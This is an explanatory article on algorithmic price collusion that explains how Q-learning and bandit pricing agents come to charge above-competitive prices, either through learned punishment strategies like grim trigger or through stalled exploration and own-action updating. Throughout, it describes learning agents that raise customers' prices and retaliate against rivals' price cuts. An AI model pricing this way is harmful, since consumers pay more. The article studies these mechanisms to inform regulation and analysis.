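# Telling strategic misbehavior from learning failure in reinforcement learning agents

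## What is the difference between a collusive strategy and a failure to learn?

In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and over time comes to favor those that have earned high rewards. When several agents learn side by side, each one's reward depends on what the others do, and they sometimes settle on outcomes that benefit them all but harm someone else. In the case economists have studied far more closely than any other, sellers leave their pricing to learning programs, and the programs end up charging more than competition would allow, although nobody told them to. This is usually called algorithmic collusion, but whether the name fits depends on why the prices are high.

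*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) describes how pricing software might come to collude. Two firms sell the same books online. Each firm's manager, unaware that the other is doing the same, hands pricing to a learning program too complex for either manager to understand. Profits dip a little at first. Then prices and profits start to rise, and both managers decide to keep the software.

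An observer who sees only the prices can explain them in two ways. Each program may have learned that the other responds to a price cut by lowering its own prices, which makes the cut unprofitable. Or a price cut might be very profitable, but neither program has learned that.

### Q-learning

Much of the research on this question uses Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table. For every situation it can meet, and every action open to it there, the table holds a Q-value: a running estimate of the total profit, now and later, that will follow from taking that action in that situation. After each period the agent corrects a single entry:

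Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation in which the agent acted, a the action it took, π the profit it earned, and s′ the situation that followed. The last term is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one period's experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0 only the current profit counts, while at δ = 0.95 a profit ten periods away counts about 60 percent as much as the same profit now.

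Suppose the estimate for some price is 6.00, charging that price earns 0.30, and the best Q-value in the next situation is 6.20. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the bracketed term is 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.19, and the estimate rises from 6.00 to about 6.03. No other entry changes.

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never learn about actions whose first estimates were low, so the designer makes it experiment. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise, and ε usually decays to zero. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set ε = e^(−βt), where t counts periods. With β = 0.000004, the value they examined most closely, the agent still acts at random two times in three after 100,000 periods, and less than one time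 in fifty after a million.

A single agent in a stable environment will provably find the best policy if it keeps trying every action often enough. Two agents that train against each other have no such guarantee, because each is part of the other's environment and changes whenever it explores or learns. When exploration dies out, an agent may have found the best response to its rival, or it may have settled on a policy that only looks best because its estimates are out of date.

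### The standard market

Most later work copies or varies the experiment of Calvano and colleagues. Two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1, offer similar but not identical products and set their prices at the same moment. Demand follows the logit model, in which a lower price draws customers away gradually, both from the rival and from buying nothing at all. The first seller's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

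and its profit is (p₁ − 1) · q₁. Two benchmarks follow from these formulas. At the Nash price, about 1.473, neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round; this is the competitive benchmark. At the monopoly price, about 1.925, the sellers' joint profit is as large as it can be. Each seller earns 0.2229 per period at the Nash price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price, 51 percent more.

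The agents choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from about 1.43 to 1.97. Each sees only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 Q-values per agent. At the usual setting, random exploration alone visits each Q-value about 20 times. Training stops once neither agent's preferred price has changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 consecutive periods. Reaching that point takes from 400,000 to several million periods.

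Researchers use a collusion index to express how high prices end up, with 0 as the Nash benchmark and 1 as the monopoly benchmark. Calvano and colleagues calculate it from profits, dividing the average profit minus the Nash profit by the monopoly profit minus the Nash profit. They found values between 0.70 and 0.90, and *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), a replication that translated their code from Fortran into Python, confirms the range. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) apply the same formula to prices and report a mean of 0.668 over 1,024 pairs of agents.

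These figures are closer than they look. A value of 0.668 on the price scale corresponds to an average price of about 1.775. Two sellers who both charge 1.775 earn 0.322 each, which is 0.87 on the profit scale. Profit hardly changes near the monopoly price, so a pair that has moved two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price already earns most of the extra profit.

Despite its name, the index does not measure collusion. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) point out in *Artificial Collusion* that two sellers who charge the monopoly price whatever the other does get a perfect score, even though either could undercut the other without retaliation.

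### How repetition can hold prices up

Den Boer and colleagues cut the market down to two prices, the monopoly price ("high") and the Nash price ("low"). One seller's profit in a round is then:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller prices high** | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| **Seller prices low** | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a seller earns more by pricing low, whatever its rival does. If the rival prices high, the low price earns 0.3679 and the high price earns 0.3375. If the rival prices low, the low price earns 0.2229 and the high price earns 0.1180. Both sellers therefore price low, although both would earn more if they both priced high.

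If they meet again and again, and can react to what happened last time, other outcomes become possible. With two prices and a memory of one round, an agent can find itself in only four situations, so its whole policy fits into four entries. Den Boer and colleagues write C ("comply") for the high price and D ("defect") for the low one, and list the entries in a fixed order:

| Rule | Both priced high | Only the rival priced low | Only the agent priced low | Both priced low |
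|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger (CDDD)** | high | low | low | low |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift (CDDC)** | high | low | low | high |
| **All defect (DDDD)** | low | low | low | low |

Grim trigger sets the high price only if both sellers did so in the previous round. When two agents both use it, a single undercut ends the high prices for good, because each agent prices low again after a round in which both priced low. Win-stay-lose-shift differs only in that it sets the high price after such a round. When two agents both use it, an undercut leads both to price low for one round and then return to the high price.

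With δ = 0.95, two grim-trigger agents who never deviate each earn 0.3375 per round, which has a present value of 0.3375 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.75. An agent that undercuts earns 0.3679 once and 0.2229 in every later round, for a present value of about 4.60. Undercutting is less profitable than colluding for any δ above (0.3679 − 0.3375) / (0.3679 − 0.2229), or about 0.21. Win-stay-lose-shift punishes more mildly. The undercutter gains 0.0304 now and loses 0.1146 in the next round, after which profits return to 0.3375. Undercutting is then less profitable for any δ above 0.0304 / 0.1146, or about 0.27. In the full market, a seller can choose a more profitable undercut than the Nash price, and Calvano and colleagues put the threshold for grim trigger there at about 0.4.

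Four entries with two options each give 16 rules, and so 256 pairs of rules. Den Boer and colleagues checked every pair by computer to find those in which each rule is a best response to the other, meaning the plan that earns the most against it. Only three pairs ever meet this condition, and in each of them both agents follow the same rule: all defect, grim trigger, or win-stay-lose-shift. (With 15 prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits, which is too many to check.) All defect is plain competition. The other two keep prices high by punishing defection, but under grim trigger a single exploratory low price leads to low prices forever. Den Boer and colleagues remark that whether grim trigger counts as collusion depends on whether one expects collusion to survive a single defection.

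They then trained pairs of Q-learning agents on the two-price game 1,000 times, with δ = 0.95. About 41 percent of the pairs settled on win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4 percent on grim trigger and 3.6 percent on all defect. The remaining 53 percent settled on combinations in which at least one agent could have done better. Even so, both agents were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, much more often than they settled on pairs of rules that could justify it.

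Some Q-learning programs do learn to punish deviations. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on whether people will hand their pricing to software, the Q-learning program had learned in training to punish a deviation for one period and then cooperate again. But it can be hard to tell whether a given program has learned such a rule.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

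*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) gave the two explanations for high prices their current names. Collusion is genuine when reward-punishment strategies sustain the high prices. An agent with such a strategy keeps its price high while its rival does, and responds to a deviation in a way that makes deviating unprofitable. Collusion is spurious when high prices persist because the agents fail to find a more profitable action.

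The difference shows up in an agent's Q-table. In the two-price game with δ = 0.95, after a round in which both sellers priced high, staying high against a win-stay-lose-shift rival is worth 6.75 and undercutting once is worth 6.67. An agent whose estimates are close to these values will rightly stay high. If the rival instead always prices high, staying high is still worth 6.75, but pricing low from now on is worth 0.3679 / 0.05, or 7.36. An agent whose estimate for the low price is stuck below 6.75 will still keep its price high, and will earn less than it could in every period. Once exploration has ended, it never tries the low price, so it never corrects the estimate.

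In both cases, the agent's table ranks the low price below the high one, and the market record shows only high prices. The ranking is correct if the agents are colluding and wrong if the agent has failed to learn. Whether it is correct depends on how the other agent would respond to an undercut, which the record doesn't show because no undercut occurs.

Sometimes an agent's design alone rules out a collusive strategy. An agent with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut. An agent with δ = 0 gives future losses no weight, so no punishment can outweigh an immediate gain. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak reported that Q-learning agents in a market where firms choose quantities held back output and so raised prices, which they called collusion. The agents did this with memory and foresight, but did it even more without them, which Calvano and colleagues (in the 2020 paper) take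 as a sign that the agents had failed to learn. They call such cases "collusion by mistake", a phrase borrowed from research on airline-style revenue management. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) likewise distinguishes high prices among memoryless programs from reward-punishment collusion, and counts at least three related phenomena that go by the same name.

### What the definition should require

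Most of this vocabulary rests on Harrington's definition, under which firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high-price outcome and punish it for departing. The link between what a firm does today and what its rivals do tomorrow defines collusion, and the high price is only a result. A government price floor above the competitive level, for example, raises prices without collusion. Harrington compares collusion to a contract that no court enforces. The punishment must be severe enough to make compliance worthwhile, and it must be credible, meaning that the other firms would find it in their own interest to carry it out.

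*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) states this as a formal condition. A set of strategies is collusive if it contains a path of play for the agents to follow, it contains a punishment path for each agent that begins when that agent deviates, and the path of play leaves some third party worse off than the Nash outcome would. The last requirement excludes harmless cooperation, which threats can support just as well.

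Other authors use the word "collusion" more broadly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, applies it to any prices above the one-round Nash level that learning algorithms reach without being instructed to. This definition does not distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, complain that this usage is common in machine learning. Three of the nine peer-reviewed studies in their summary table never forced an agent to deviate, so they could not have observed any punishment. Calvano and colleagues did force deviations in 2020, and reported that the rival cut its price in response.

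Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take a rival view, which they credit to den Boer and his coauthors. They set aside the language of threats and ask only whether each policy is optimal against the other. In their view, a pricing algorithm is neither tempted nor deterred, but one can always compute whether its policy is a best response to its partner's. The advantage is that this question has a definite answer for any pair of policies, so nobody has to decide whether a given dip in price "looks like" retaliation.

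But optimality alone is too weak a test for collusion. Two competing agents that always price low pass it, and agents can also pass it with high prices and no punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2025) describes a repeated pricing game in which one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution, without reacting to the other seller, who learns the best response to that distribution. Each strategy is optimal against the other, and both sellers earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue in a market where competition would leave them with almost none. In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) objects to the title, arguing that the second seller only adapts to the demand it faces, as any competent pricing program must. Collusion takes at least two complicit parties and here there is only one, so Hartline calls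 the outcome non-competitive but not collusive.

Retaliation alone is no better as a test of collusion. Two grim-trigger agents with a discount factor of 0.1 still answer an undercut with low prices forever, but keeping to the high price is worth 0.375 and undercutting is worth 0.393, so the punishment does not deter undercutting. Establishing genuine collusion therefore requires showing that deviating would not raise an agent's payoff, and that the rival's response is the reason. The best-response calculation settles the first point, which is the one that bears directly on whether the agents failed to learn.

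Den Boer and colleagues go further and ask whether a seller should use Q-learning at all. They compared it with Exp3, a standard method that chooses a price more often the more profit it has earned so far. At a discount factor of 0.9999, a seller facing a Q-learning rival scored 0.49 with Q-learning and 0.62 with Exp3 on an index of total discounted profit, and the switch lowered the rival's score to 0.26. At a discount factor of 0.95, the two methods did equally well, because future profits lose nearly all their weight before much has happened. So a pair of policies can be optimal when strategies are limited to one-period memory, even though the programs that produced them are a poor choice for the firms. This is a sensible objection to forecasts that Q-learning will spread through real markets, but it doesn't show what a given pair of trained agents is doing.

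### Why the reason matters

A customer pays the same price of 1.775 whether the threat of retaliation or a failure to learn keeps it there. But the reason affects what can be done about the price and who can be held responsible for it.

Firms may keep pricing programs that grossly fail to optimize if those programs raise profits. Calvano and colleagues argued in 2020 that firms would quickly discard such programs, so an antitrust authority need only worry about high prices set by competent ones. But Harrington's two managers judge their software by whether profits have gone up, and in the two-price game a pair of agents stuck at the high price by mistake earns 0.3375 each, where competition would give 0.2229. A manager would see that gain but not the further gain available from an undercut that the program never tried.

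The right remedy depends on the mechanism. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes to detect and dismantle the punishment structure without acting on the price level directly. This can work only where punishment keeps prices high. If the agents have merely failed to explore, there is no such structure to dismantle, and better learning might lower prices without intervention. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso make the general point that a regulator can monitor an outcome but can deter only an agent that carries a rule. Hartline is less hopeful that regulators can tell the cases apart, because a naive seller and a manipulative one may look alike from outside. He concludes that keeping prices competitive requires regulating both. Assigning responsibility is harder still, because liability under competition law generally depends on whether firms agreed to restrain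 competition, and a high price that two programs reached by failing to learn is poor evidence of an agreement.

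## Can too little exploration produce high prices without any threat?

Agents with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, so the threat of punishment cannot explain why two such agents charge high prices. In most of the explanations that economists have found, the main cause is how the agents explore.

### How an estimate gets stuck

Suppose two memoryless agents, each with one Q-value per price, play the two-price game with δ = 0, so that each Q-value is an estimate of one round's profit. Exploration has ended, and each agent values the high price at 0.36 and the low price at 0.30. Both choose the high price and earn 0.3375. With a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate of 0.36 falls to 0.357, then to 0.354, and eventually settles at 0.3375. That is still above 0.30, so neither agent tries the low price or learns that undercutting pays 0.3679.

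The estimate of 0.30 may have been correct until the rival stopped exploring. The low price earns 0.30 on average against a rival that prices low a little less than half the time, as an exploring rival might.

A single trial of the low price would not correct the estimate. Suppose one agent tries the low price at long intervals while the other keeps pricing high. Each trial moves the estimate 15 percent of the way toward 0.3679, so it rises to 0.310, 0.319, 0.326, 0.332 and 0.338. The low price looks better than the high one only after the fifth trial. If the agent acts at random in one period out of a hundred, and half of its random actions are low prices, five trials take about 1,000 periods.

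Even then, competition need not follow. The agent switches to the low price. Its rival earns only 0.1180 each time it is undercut, and after two such rounds it switches too. Both now earn 0.2229, so their estimates for the low price fall, and each agent returns to the high price once its old estimate for that price is larger. In this example, both agents return together, nine periods after the fifth trial. They earn 0.3375 and are stuck again, now with estimates of only about 0.27 for the low price. The prices look like a price war followed by a truce, although neither agent keeps a record of the undercut.

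### Two ways of exploring

In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues asked whether how agents explore determines if they get stuck. Their two sellers offer identical products at a unit cost of 1, buyers will pay up to 2, and the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Each agent chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices. When the agents have no memory, the only equilibrium is for both to charge the lowest price above cost, about 1.07.

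Some of the agents explored through optimistic initialization, with all their Q-values set too high at the start. Such an agent tries a price, earns less than it estimated, and lowers that estimate, so another price then looks best. It works through the prices this way until its estimates are realistic. The other agents used ε-greedy exploration, which sometimes picks a price at random. Their Q-values started at the average profit against a rival that picks prices at random, so the starting values gave them no extra reason to explore. At the paper's decay rate, a memoryless agent makes about 2,500 random choices, or roughly 170 for each price.

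Calvano and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times. Prices ended far above cost with optimistic initialization, but with random exploration they almost always ended at 1.07 and never more than one step higher. On a finer grid of 100 prices, the randomly exploring agents' prices fell almost exactly to cost. Mixtures of the two methods produced prices in between, which were closer to cost when there was more random exploration.

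Optimistic initialization fails here because an agent stops trying a price as soon as the price's estimated value falls below the others, whatever the rival was doing at the time. If the rival later changes its behavior, the agent has no reason to try that price again. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning warns against the method in changing environments for this reason, and a learning rival makes the environment change. With random exploration, the agent tries every price many times, including late in training, when the rival's behavior has begun to settle.

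But the comparison changes the amount of exploration along with the method, so we can't conclude from it that randomness alone makes the difference. Calvano and colleagues themselves blame the amount when they attribute the high prices that Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 to random exploration that died out too quickly for the agents to learn.

### How much exploration is enough?

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that the amount of exploration matters. They simulated battery operators that buy and sell electricity, each using a simple learning program whose only inputs were past market prices and its own payoffs. The programs quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argued that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than any sophistication in the programs.

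Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) tested the idea more directly in a follow-up, *Collusion by mistake*. They first analyzed two memoryless Q-learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma. If the agents explore at a constant rate forever, they do not end up cooperating. But if both agents' estimates come to favor cooperation and exploration then fades too quickly, they never learn to compete. Next, the researchers simulated a market in which firms choose quantities, using agents that remember one period, and varied the agents' exploration rate at the end of training. Agents that ended at 10 percent cooperated less than those that ended at 0.1 percent.

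The two groups agree that agents without memory compete if they explore enough at random, but they disagree about agents with memory. Calvano and colleagues hold that these agents learn to punish when they explore at random and care enough about the future. Abada and colleagues recommend ruling out insufficient exploration before looking for genuine collusion. Their simulations with memory don't settle the disagreement, because more exploration could reduce cooperation either by correcting stale estimates or by disrupting a scheme of rewards and punishments. When two agents each act at random 10 percent of the time, at least one departs from its preferred action in about one period out of five. A rule such as grim trigger, under which an agent punishes a single low price forever, could hardly keep prices high under those conditions.

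It is also unclear how much exploration is enough. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied memoryless agents that explore at a constant rate in a prisoner's dilemma. For one set of payoffs, the agents had to act at random about 70 percent of the time before mutual defection was guaranteed, far more than designers normally allow.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, proved a more general result for markets in which the cheaper seller takes all the customers. Without exploration, two memoryless Q-learning agents can stay at any shared price forever. If they keep exploring, however rarely, only the Nash price lasts in the long run. Reaching it can take very long, though, and in their simulations the time needed grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor rose.

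Exploration itself causes some of this delay. With δ = 0.95, two agents stuck at the high price in the two-price game value it at 6.75. If both happen to try the low price in the same round, each earns 0.2229 and adds the discounted value of its best action, which is still the high price. Its estimate for the low price therefore moves toward 0.2229 + 0.95 × 6.75, or 6.64. But pricing low forever against a rival that does the same is worth only 4.46, so experiments can make agents greatly overvalue low prices. When the agents do switch to low prices, they earn less than they estimated, and both may jump back to high prices, as they did in the worked example. Each such episode lowers the inflated estimates a little, but new experiments raise them again. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one agent from experimenting with unprofitable prices, the pair reached the Nash price in a manageable time.

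Random exploration worked well in the 2023 experiments of Calvano and colleagues, but it does not reliably prevent high prices, and firms may not want it to. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, let the owners of two memoryless Q-learning agents choose how much their agents would explore. He proved that in every equilibrium of this choice, both owners earn more than the Nash profit. In his simulations, an owner could gain by exploring more than its rival, because its agent learned sooner that defection pays and exploited the slower agent in the meantime. Owners therefore chose more exploration than was best for their joint profit, but not enough to produce the competitive outcome.

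### Price experiments that move together

Many sellers use algorithms simpler than Q-learning with a long horizon, such as bandit algorithms. A bandit algorithm tries a set of actions, records the average profit from each, and balances trying uncertain actions against repeating good ones. *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies two competing sellers whose bandit algorithms ignore the rival's price, so each seller experiments with prices as though it were alone in the market.

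Each seller uses a method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". It adds a bonus to each price's average profit, larger for prices the seller has tried less often, and picks the price with the highest total. Only ties are broken at random. In the first two rounds of the two-price game, each seller tries each price once. If both start with the same price, both record 0.3375 for the high price and 0.2229 for the low one. If they start with different prices, both record 0.1180 for the high price and 0.3679 for the low one. Either way, the two sellers now have identical records, so they choose the same price in every round from the third on, and a high price always earns 0.3375 and a low price 0.2229. Hansen, Misra and Pai proved that in a game of this kind, with no randomness in demand, the share of rounds at the low price shrinks to zero.

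Random demand can stop the sellers' prices from moving together, because it gives the sellers different records. In the main simulations, two sellers chose among 91 prices, with a Nash price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. When the noise in profits was ten times as large as the strongest signal, the median price after two million periods was 0.47. It was 0.64 when noise and signal were equal, and 0.75 when the signal was ten times as large as the noise. As the noise fell across this range, the share of runs in which the two prices ended within a cent of each other rose from 3 to 69 percent. With an ε-greedy method that picked a random price one percent of the time, the median price stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

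Matching prices can mislead a seller about demand. In these simulations, each seller's sales are 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If the rival stays at 0.40, the seller faces demand of 0.72 − 0.9p, and its profit is highest at a price of 0.40. If the rival's price always equals its own, the seller observes demand of 0.48 − 0.3p, and its profit is highest at 0.80, the monopoly price. Customers seem less sensitive to the seller's price than they are because the rival's price rises at the same time. The seller leaves out the rival's price and attributes the combined effect of both prices to its own, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

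Hansen, Misra and Pai also looked at prices for 830 products on Amazon. For products with steadier demand, the top two sellers' prices moved together more closely and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the mechanism, but they could not see which pricing methods the sellers used, and they do not claim that the mechanism explains the pattern.

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, extended the argument to a wide range of bandit algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma. Their sellers do not know that they have a competitor. What matters is how much randomness remains in each seller's choices:

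| How the algorithm explores | Example | Do two such sellers settle on the high price? |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps some randomness | ε-greedy with constant ε | Never in the long run, provided their choice probabilities settle down |
| Starts at random, then stops | ε-greedy with decaying ε | Sometimes |
| Has no randomness | UCB | Always, if both use the same algorithm and settings |

This pattern depends on what they call synchronicity, which is how often, when a seller chooses a given price, its rival chooses the same one. To compare games, they rescale profits so that undercutting earns 1 and being undercut earns 0. On that scale, the two-price game pays about 0.88 when both sellers price high and 0.42 when both price low. The high price then looks better to a seller if 0.88 times its synchronicity at the high price plus 0.58 times its synchronicity at the low price exceeds 1. Two sellers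 who choose independently and with equal odds match half the time at each price, so the sum is 0.73 and both learn that the low price is better. If they always match, the sum is 1.46 and both learn that the high price is better.

Longer exploration makes high prices less likely for some of these algorithms. If sellers explore at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to the best-looking price, the chance that both commit to the high price falls exponentially with the number of rounds. Slowing the decay of ε prevents high prices less reliably, and can even bring sellers closer to the point at which the high price looks better. For slowly decaying ε, Douglas and colleagues give a rule of thumb that sellers probably end up at the high price if the rescaled profit from both pricing low is less than a quarter of the profit from both pricing high. In the two-price game the ratio is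 nearly a half, so two such sellers would probably compete.

Sellers can also reach high prices when they aren't exactly alike. Douglas and colleagues gave two UCB sellers different exploration settings, and 41.3 percent of 73,000 simulated games still ended at the high price. When one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7 percent did. We also can't expect firms to choose the algorithms that always compete. A designer who thinks only about a single seller would avoid an algorithm that never stops acting at random, because it keeps giving up profit on experiments it no longer needs, at least in a market that doesn't change.

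### Fitting demand without the rival

Some firms estimate a demand curve from their own sales and then charge the price that maximizes profit on that curve. If the estimate leaves out the rival's price, the demand model is wrong, or misspecified. Two papers from 2026 study what happens when every seller leaves it out, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that first set prices independently at random for a period. They then stop experimenting, and each period they refit their demand curves and charge the price that looks best. Final prices exceed the Nash price if the sellers' average starting prices were similar and either all above or all below the Nash price. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible combinations of starting averages meet this condition.

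The starting prices are independent, so the misleading correlation develops only afterward. Sellers that start from similar prices adjust in the same direction, so each one's history shows its own price moving with its rivals' prices. Baek and colleagues can predict where prices end up if the sellers share the same average starting price and have experimented only slightly. If that average is between the Nash and monopoly prices, prices stay there. If it is below the Nash price, they rise to the monopoly price. High prices also appeared in simulations with differentiated products and nonlinear demand, fitted to apartment rents in Greater Boston.

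Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, call sellers that ignore their rivals' prices "oblivious" and compare them with "informed" sellers that include those prices in their estimates. Every seller adds small random changes to its price. If these changes do not shrink over time, prices converge to the competitive level even when all sellers are oblivious. If they do shrink, one of a range of outcomes occurs at random. In simulations with two oblivious sellers whose random changes shrank at the same rate, most runs ended above the Nash price. When one seller's changes shrank much more slowly than the other's, prices clustered around the Nash price.

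The two papers are compatible, because the sellers of Baek and colleagues stop experimenting, while those who reach the competitive price in Wu and Zeevi's model keep experimenting. The two teams differ in how much they expect the high prices to matter. Wu and Zeevi point out that a seller who explores more than its oblivious rivals learns to respond well to their prices, which pushes the others to explore more too. Informed sellers, who take their rivals' prices into account, do better still. When sellers can choose whether to be informed, the only equilibrium is for all of them to be, and prices are then competitive. Conjeaud found the reverse because the owners in his model could adjust only how much their agents explored and could not replace a memoryless agent with a better-informed one. Whether real firms would correct these mistakes therefore depends on which parts of their pricing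 software they can change and whether they notice that anything is wrong.

### What memory might add

All of these sellers raise prices without any rule for punishing a rival, so a high price is not evidence of a threat. Agents with memory may still make threats. Most of these experiments used agents that could not have retaliated, so they are good evidence that prices can rise in other ways, but they don't show how often agents learn to retaliate when they can. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that Q-learning firms can reach high prices either through grim-trigger policies or through "naive collusion", which is not an equilibrium unless the price would already be an equilibrium in a single round.

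The 2023 experiments of Calvano and colleagues suggest that memory affects prices. Random exploration brought memoryless agents' prices down to 1.07, but patient agents with a one-period memory still charged high prices. The agents with memory may have learned to punish undercutting, as Calvano and colleagues believe. But memory also raises the number of Q-values from 15 to 3,375, so the same amount of exploration gives an agent far less experience of each one.

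## Does the way agents update their estimates create the outcome?

A Q-learning agent can hold a wrong estimate for a long time because it uses own-action updating, which revises only the Q-value of the action it has just taken. If the agent could work out what its other actions would have earned, it could revise all its Q-values every period, including those for prices it never charges. This is called counterfactual updating, and it keeps an estimate of current profit from going out of date just because the agent has stopped trying the price.

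### Two meanings of "synchronous"

Economists use "synchronous" and "asynchronous" in two senses. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes use the words to describe how a single agent updates, calling own-action updating "asynchronous" and counterfactual updating "synchronous". Ivan Conjeaud, Gaspard Abel and Argyris Kalogeratos, in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, instead call two agents synchronous if they change their prices at the same moment. Such agents can use either way of updating. In the standard market, agents set prices simultaneously and use own-action updating, so the market is asynchronous in the first sense and synchronous in the second.

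Own-action updating is the ordinary Q-learning rule. An agent that takes action a while its rival takes action b revises one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π(a, b) + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Under counterfactual updating, it makes the same kind of revision for every action x that it could have taken:

Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, x) + α · [π(x, b) + δ · max Q(sₓ, a′)]

Here π(x, b) is the profit x would have earned against the rival's actual choice b, and sₓ is the situation that would have followed.

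Agents that stay at the high price under own-action updating can leave it under counterfactual updating. The two memoryless agents with δ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.15 initially value the high price at 0.36 and the low price at 0.30. With own-action updating, they price high forever. With counterfactual updating, each round at the high price also moves the estimate for the low price toward 0.3679, the profit from undercutting. After seven rounds, the low price stands at 0.346 and the high price at 0.345, so both agents switch to the low price. From then on, the low price earns 0.2229 and the high price would have earned 0.1180, so the estimate for the high price falls faster and neither agent switches back.

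### Prices under the two rules

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares the update rules in a market where two sellers offer identical goods at a unit cost of 2. Buyers pay up to 10, the cheaper seller takes the whole market, and sellers that tie share it. Sellers choose from 100 possible prices, and the two Nash prices, 2.03 and 2.13, are just above cost. The agents have no memory, ignore the future, and explore through optimistic initialization.

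With own-action updating, 100 runs ended at prices between 5.06 and 10, with a median of 8.34. With counterfactual updating, all 100 runs ended at 2.13. These runs took about 105 periods, while the slowest own-action runs took about 4,600.

In one own-action run, the agents settled on a price of 8.89 after 1,645 periods. Sharing the market at that price earns each seller 3.45, and undercutting by one step would earn 6.79. But an agent that once tried the lower price while its rival was charging even less earned nothing and lowered its estimate of that price's profit. If that estimate is now below 3.45, the agent has no reason to try the price again. Two own-action agents can settle on any price that both rank first, as long as sharing the market there earns more than they expect from any other price.

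*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023), the longer version of this work, proves a result that also covers other kinds of demand. Agents that ignore the future and update counterfactually can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. While the rival's price stays fixed, the estimate for each price converges to the profit that price would earn against it, so the price with the highest estimate is the most profitable one. With own-action updating, agents can settle at any price on the grid if their starting estimates vary widely enough.

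As the number of sellers grew, fewer runs with own-action agents ended above the Nash prices. The share fell from 100 percent with two sellers to 71.5 percent with three, 19.9 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten. With differentiated products, though, it was still about 61 percent with six sellers.

Random exploration helped less. Asker and colleagues let own-action agents experiment for 10,000 periods before they settled. At the strongest setting, the agents were still acting at random 40 percent of the time when the experiments stopped, and the median price was 4.15. In the 2023 study by Calvano and colleagues, randomly exploring agents priced almost at cost. This may be because they started from neutral estimates and tried each price at random about 170 times, while Asker and colleagues' agents started from inflated estimates and tried each price about 45 times.

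### Partial knowledge and weight on the future

To compute exact counterfactuals, a seller must know its rival's price and how demand responds to both prices. Asker and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the seller knows only that raising its price never increases sales. If it sold nothing at 6, it would have sold nothing at 7 either, so it lowers its estimates for all higher prices. In general, the seller calculates the profit it would have made by selling the same quantity at another price. This profit is an upper limit for higher prices and a lower limit for lower prices. The seller revises an estimate only if it violates the limit. This rule reduced final prices to between 2.03 and 3.84, with a median of 2.13.

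In the 2023 paper, they also gave the agents a discount factor of 0.95 and a memory of the last period's prices, on a coarser grid of 25 prices. Median prices were then much higher under every rule:

| Updating rule | No memory, δ = 0 | One-period memory, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Own-action** | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| **Counterfactual, knowing only that demand slopes down** | 2.13 | 7.50 |
| **Counterfactual, exact** | 2.13 | 6.25 |
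| *Highest Nash price* | 2.13 | 2.51 |

A third seller lowered the median to 3.34 with exact counterfactuals, but only to 9.17 with own-action updating.

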